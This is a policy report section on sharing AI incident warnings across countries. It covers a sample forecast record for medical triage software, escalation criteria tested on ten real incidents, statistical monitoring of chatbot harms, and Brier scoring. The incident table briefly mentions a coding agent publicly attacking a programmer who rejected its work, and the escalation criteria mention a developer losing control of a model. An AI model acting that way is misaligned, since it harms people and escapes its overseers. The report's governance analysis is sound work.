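|---|---|
| Warning | No. 14, opened 23 August 2027 |
| System | Software that ranks callers to a night-time medical phone line, version 3.2 |
| Evidence | Newspaper report of 22 August; foreign health ministry's confirmation of 21 September |
| Failure mode | Ranks heart attacks in women too low, and no nurse reviews low rankings |
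| Where the cause lies | Model (foreign ministry's tests); institution (its published rules) |
| Harm rate abroad | 25 callers harmed in 2.5 million calls, or 10 per million |
| Link to the home country | Same product and version |
| Exposure at home | Opens 31 October 2027; about 200,000 calls a year |
| Known differences | Ambulances arrive sooner at home |
| Unknown differences | Accuracy in the home language |
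| What counts as recurrence | The system ranks a woman's heart attack as able to wait, and two independent cardiologists agree that the delay killed or permanently injured her |
| Deadline | 31 October 2028, or the 200,000th call if that comes later |
| Forecasts on 21 September | 38% that a test on recorded calls finds the fault; 25% that the harm recurs if nobody acts |
| Decision maker | Director of urgent care; written answer due 28 September |
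| Action | 24 September: the director orders the test |
| Next review | 8 October, or on any change of version, staffing or rules |
| Outcome | Blank until the deadline |

The definition of recurrence is deliberately narrow. If the system instead ranks strokes too low, that is a different failure, which gets its own record and does not count as a success for warning 14. The deadline depends partly on the number of calls because a first year with few calls would provide little evidence.

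The 38% combines the 25% with the test's 90% and 20% chances of finding the fault in the earlier example (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 ≈ 0.38). A forecast of the test result is useful because the team can score it within weeks, and a nurse who prevents the harm does not change the result.

Nobody should overwrite a forecast. If the team changes its mind, it adds a new line with a new date.

### Sorting incidents that concern other countries

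Gomez and colleagues have designed a set of rules for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They started with 27 possible considerations from AI law and from fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety, and reduced them to eight criteria. An assessor applies them in order:

| Criterion | What the assessor checks |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Whether AI helped cause the incident, and how certain that is |
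| 2. Scope | Whether existing law excludes the subject, such as military use |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Whether AI assisted with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, somebody stole a model's weights, or the developer lost control |
| 4. Pattern | Whether recent incidents share the same root cause, in which case the assessor judges them together |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and whether it reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale |
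| 6. Spread | Whether containing the harm requires several countries |
| 7. Irreversibility | Whether permanent damage in one country affects others |
| 8. Near miss | Whether a narrow escape revealed a failure mode that others may have |

The outcome is "escalate" if countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" if sharing information or offering help is enough, and "discard" if no international response is needed. The third criterion does not require proof of harm. It resembles the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. A developer that sees its model help someone design a weapon usually cannot see what that person does next, so waiting for confirmed harm could mean responding too late.

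The researchers tried the criteria on ten incidents:

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Chinese-linked hackers' use of Claude Code for espionage; Grok's sexualised images; psychological harm from chatbots; Russian influence campaigns using AI; propaganda planted in AI training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent's public attack on a programmer who had rejected its work |
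| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot in India; the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best for sudden, serious events with a clear cause, such as the espionage campaign. They also caught a danger that had caused little harm so far. Security researchers got into the agent platform's database in less than three minutes and found 1.5 million access tokens there. The harm scored only 2 or 3, but an attacker could have caused harm scoring 4 or 5, so the near-miss criterion produced an alert.

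The Grok and chatbot cases were harder. No single image or conversation was serious enough to escalate, so the researchers judged many of them together. Even then, each case reached level 3 in several categories of harm but level 4 in none, and the scale has no way to combine scores across categories. The researchers therefore relied on their own judgment that the harm was severe when they escalated both cases, and another team using the same scale could have reached a different result.

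This exercise is useful practice but a weak test of accuracy, because the people who designed the criteria also chose the ten incidents and decided which outcomes were right. They also included few minor incidents, so the results don't show how many false alarms the criteria would raise in a normal week.

A home agency also needs to know whether the same harm will happen in its own country. The researchers discarded the school shooting case because the AI had not helped cause the attack. But if OpenAI handles violent conversations the same way everywhere, police in other countries have good reason to ask about its procedure. The deaths on the phone line would probably produce an alert, and a ministry about to open the same service needs nothing more.

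### Harms that build up slowly

Reporting rules are usually written for events with a date. The psychological harm that chatbots may do to some heavy users has no clear beginning or end, and it may be impossible to tell from one conversation whether the person would have suffered without the chatbot. Gomez and colleagues call such harms "standing conditions". Judging many conversations together makes the harm visible, but then the criteria for international spread are always met. An agency would have to either follow the rules literally and keep an alert in force permanently, or decide not to and never issue one.

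One proposal is to monitor chatbot harms the way banks monitor fraud. Banks lose money to fraud every day and escalate only when losses exceed a set tolerance. To do the same for chatbots, companies would first have to agree on what to count. OpenAI publishes the share of users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania, while a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations found a severe potential for "disempowerment" in fewer than one in 1,000. These figures can't be combined because they measure different things. Both are also one-off snapshots, so companies would then have to count continuously. A regulator could then set a normal level and decide which changes should trigger a response.

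Suppose a regulator checks a random sample of 100,000 chatbot conversations each month and normally finds 100 dangerous replies. If the replies are independent, the monthly count will usually fall between 80 and 120. An alarm triggered by counts above 130 would go off falsely about once in several decades. If an update doubles the rate of dangerous replies, the count will almost certainly trigger the alarm in the first month.

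A gradual rise is easier to miss. If dangerous replies increase by 3% a month, the expected count takes nine months to pass 130. If the regulator keeps resetting the normal level to the average of the previous 12 months, the count will stay about 21% above that average and never reach a limit set at 30%, even though dangerous replies are growing by 43% a year. Keeping the normal level fixed avoids this. Gomez and colleagues also suggest responding to sustained increases, which would catch the rise sooner.

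If 100 dangerous replies in the sample is already too many, an alarm that responds only to change will not go off while the number stays there. The regulator therefore also needs to set a maximum, based on how much harm the replies do. It needs the conversations too, which belong to the companies. Until it can get them, it could send every chatbot the same scripted messages each month and count the bad answers, although this would not measure how many people such answers hurt.

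A country where the chatbot has not launched has no baseline of its own, but it can still learn from a sudden change abroad, especially if the change follows an update that will soon reach its users.

### What governments have agreed to share

Governments discussed sharing AI incident reports several times in the autumn of 2026, but agreed on little beyond the principle.

In September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which includes a request for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". In October, officials at a closed-door meeting in Singapore asked Anthropic and OpenAI to report AI-enabled cyberattacks faster, according to *Singapore International Cyber Week* (Ng, 2026).

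Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made the most concrete proposal at an online leaders' meeting on 28 October. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), countries that joined the pilot would agree on categories of incident and what information to record, then test secure ways of exchanging it. Wong noted that most knowledge about the safety of advanced models comes from their developers, although the governments and businesses that use the models also see failures. The pilot would therefore take reports from users, and would include near misses that no law requires anyone to report.

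Participation would be voluntary. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) notes that Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting, promised further expert talks but gave no timetable. They did not say in their statement that anyone had accepted the pilot.

On 9 November, heads of state and government and company leaders signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The Dutch government's list, published the next day, has nine countries, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Singapore and Google are not on it. The declaration was open to new endorsements, so the list may have grown since (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

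The signatories of Macron's Paris Call committed to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but on how to do this they only recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. A more definite promise, to publish test results in a standard format and build a public repository for them, could help a home agency decide what to test.

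| Proposal | Position at the latest announcement |
|---|---|
| Sharing reports of serious incidents | Agreed in principle |
| Publishing test results in a standard format | Agreed, with no date |
| A body or procedure for exchanging reports | Signatories will explore whether one would help |
| Singapore's pilot | Proposed, with no announced participants |

The Future Society has proposed a plan that goes further. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* describes the plan as having six pillars, and The Future Society's website summarises its aim as incident management spread across countries. No government appears to have adopted it. There is some reason for optimism, since Ebner (2026), in a report from the Geneva Graduate Institute, found that incident reporting is among the areas where countries could most feasibly cooperate soon.

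These schemes deal almost entirely with the most advanced AI models, and the Paris text singles out cyber incidents and failures of control. None of them would cover Robodebt, which used simple averaging. To receive reports about benefit software or hospital systems, a programme will need its own agreements with foreign ombudsmen, auditors and health ministries.

### Objections to sharing

Confidentiality is the most immediate obstacle. According to The Future Society's summary, contracts usually prevent a model's developer and the organisation using it from seeing each other's data. When something goes wrong, each can plausibly blame the other. A public buyer can negotiate an exception before signing. The summary also recommends that legislators cancel non-disclosure agreements where they stop staff from reporting hazards to the authorities.

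A foreign agency needs to know only the product and its version, how much people used it, what went wrong and whether the vendor has fixed the problem. None of this requires patient records or source code. But the product's name is often what a company most wants to hide. Singapore's pilot would respect "legitimate" commercial sensitivities, and if companies decide what is legitimate, they may leave the name out.

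Aviation addresses the fear of lawsuits by investigating accidents and near misses to learn from them, without assigning blame. Copying this approach for AI could leave injured people without evidence, unless the law protects only the report and still lets courts obtain the original records.

The Future Society's summary suggests strict liability for some serious incidents, which would let victims claim compensation without proving carelessness. A company would then lose less by admitting a mistake in a report, although victims would still have to prove that its system caused the harm. Not all the experts endorsed this idea. There is also no agreement on whether a report should automatically lead to regulatory action. Companies will probably volunteer less if it does, but they may report the same fault every year without fixing it if reports never lead to action. As a compromise, the summary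 suggests requiring reports of severe incidents and keeping reports of near misses voluntary.

Companies can object that the first to report will look like the most dangerous. This is a good argument for requiring reports from all competitors and publishing each count alongside the number of users. Security is a more serious concern, because others could learn how to bypass a model's safeguards from a report that explains it. Governments can share the details privately and publish them after the vendor has fixed the fault, as already happens with many software vulnerabilities.

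### Scoring the forecasts

After the deadline, the team compares each forecast with the outcome. If a warning led to action, the team cannot fairly score a forecast that assumed nobody would act. Suppose the original forecast gave a 25% chance of harm without nurses. The phone-line test then finds the fault, which raises that chance to 60%, and the ministry hires the nurses. The team should write a new forecast on the day the ministry decides, taking the nurses into account.

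In the earlier example, if the failure mode carries over, nurses halve the expected harms from two a year to one. The chance of at least one harm then falls from 86% to 63%, so the new forecast is 60% × 63/86, or 44%. The team scores both this forecast and the 38% forecast that the test would find the fault.

The usual measure for forecasts like these is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

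B = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability that the team gave, and o is 1 if the harm recurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and the worst possible score is 1. These are ten invented warnings:

| Warning | Forecast | Recurred? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voices fool bank staff | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Companion app sends minors sexual messages | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
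| Benefit software averages yearly earnings | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| Phone line ranks heart attacks too low, with nurses | 44% | No | 0.19 |
| Delivery robots block an ambulance | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Marking software penalises second-language writers | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Scan reader misses tumours after an update | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Tenant checks confuse people with the same name | 10% | No | 0.01 |
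| Court translator reverses a witness's meaning | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| Water plant's control software overdoses chlorine | 5% | No | 0.0025 |

The squared errors add up to about 1.21, so the Brier score is 0.12. That means little until the team compares it with simple rules that require no skill:

| Rule | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every harm recurs (always 100%) | 0.70 |
| No harm recurs (always 0%) | 0.30 |
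| Always 10%, the ministry's assumed base rate | 0.25 |
| The team's forecasts | 0.12 |

The team did much better than all three rules, but ten forecasts are too few to rule out luck. If the bank fraud had not recurred, the team would have scored 0.20, the same as predicting that nothing recurs and slightly worse than always predicting 10%. The programme will probably need several years of forecasts before anyone can judge it. It should count ten warnings about the same chatbot as closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

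The simple rules are also harder to beat when harms rarely recur. If only four in 100 recur, always predicting 0% gives a Brier score of 0.04. The team should therefore publish its score alongside those of the simple rules each time, since 0.05 sounds excellent but is worse than the 0.04 from always predicting 0%.

Every recorded warning needs a probability, including warnings about harms the team thinks will not occur at home. Otherwise the team can improve its score by leaving out the difficult ones. The Brier score also does not account for harms the team never recorded. Once a year, someone outside the programme should list the AI harms that occurred at home and check which had already appeared abroad. The team may have missed some because they were reported in a language it cannot read or involved a type of system it does not monitor.

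### Measuring transfer across matched countries

One programme's scores would show how well its team forecasts harm in its own country. Measuring how often harms seen in one country later occur in another would require a study of many countries.

Researchers could start by listing 20 failure modes that first did harm during a particular year. For each, they would find five countries where people use the same system and five where they do not. All ten should be similar in income, languages, press freedom and general use of AI. The researchers would publish the list, with a definition of what counts as a recurrence of each failure mode. They would then look for each harm in its ten countries for two years.

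The comparison countries matter because some harms would occur without the shared system, through a rival product or an unrelated mistake. If the harm appears in 25% of the countries that share the system and 10% of those that do not, sharing the system is associated with a rate of harm 15 percentage points higher. To study a shared practice, such as letting software accuse people without review, the researchers would group countries by their rules instead of their software.

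With 100 cases in each group, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 25% and 10% at the usual 5% significance level. Following twenty failure modes in each of five countries would give 100 cases, but that is probably too few because a vendor's correction may reach all five countries at once, so their outcomes are not independent.

Countries also differ in how much harm becomes public. To estimate how many harms they are missing, the researchers could have two teams separately search each country. Suppose one team finds 30 harms, the other finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. If the searches are independent, the estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. The teams found 36 different harms between them, so they probably missed about four. If both teams read the same newspapers, the true number missed is likely to be higher.

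People who judge whether a case counts as a recurrence should see a summary without the product's name, so that they don't know which group the country belongs to. The researchers should also record what each government did about the foreign harm and, where possible, test the local version for the fault. Those tests would help separate countries that never had the fault from countries that caught it in time.

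Even a careful study could not prove that the shared system caused the extra harm, because countries that adopt a product early may also take more risks with it. A staggered launch would provide better evidence if the vendor chose the order for reasons unrelated to safety, such as which translations were ready first. Researchers could then compare the change in harm after each country's launch with the change over the same period in countries still waiting.

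The study would take at least three years, including one to list failures and two for follow-up. By then vendors would have replaced many of the models involved. The study's findings about administrative practices would probably stay useful for longer.
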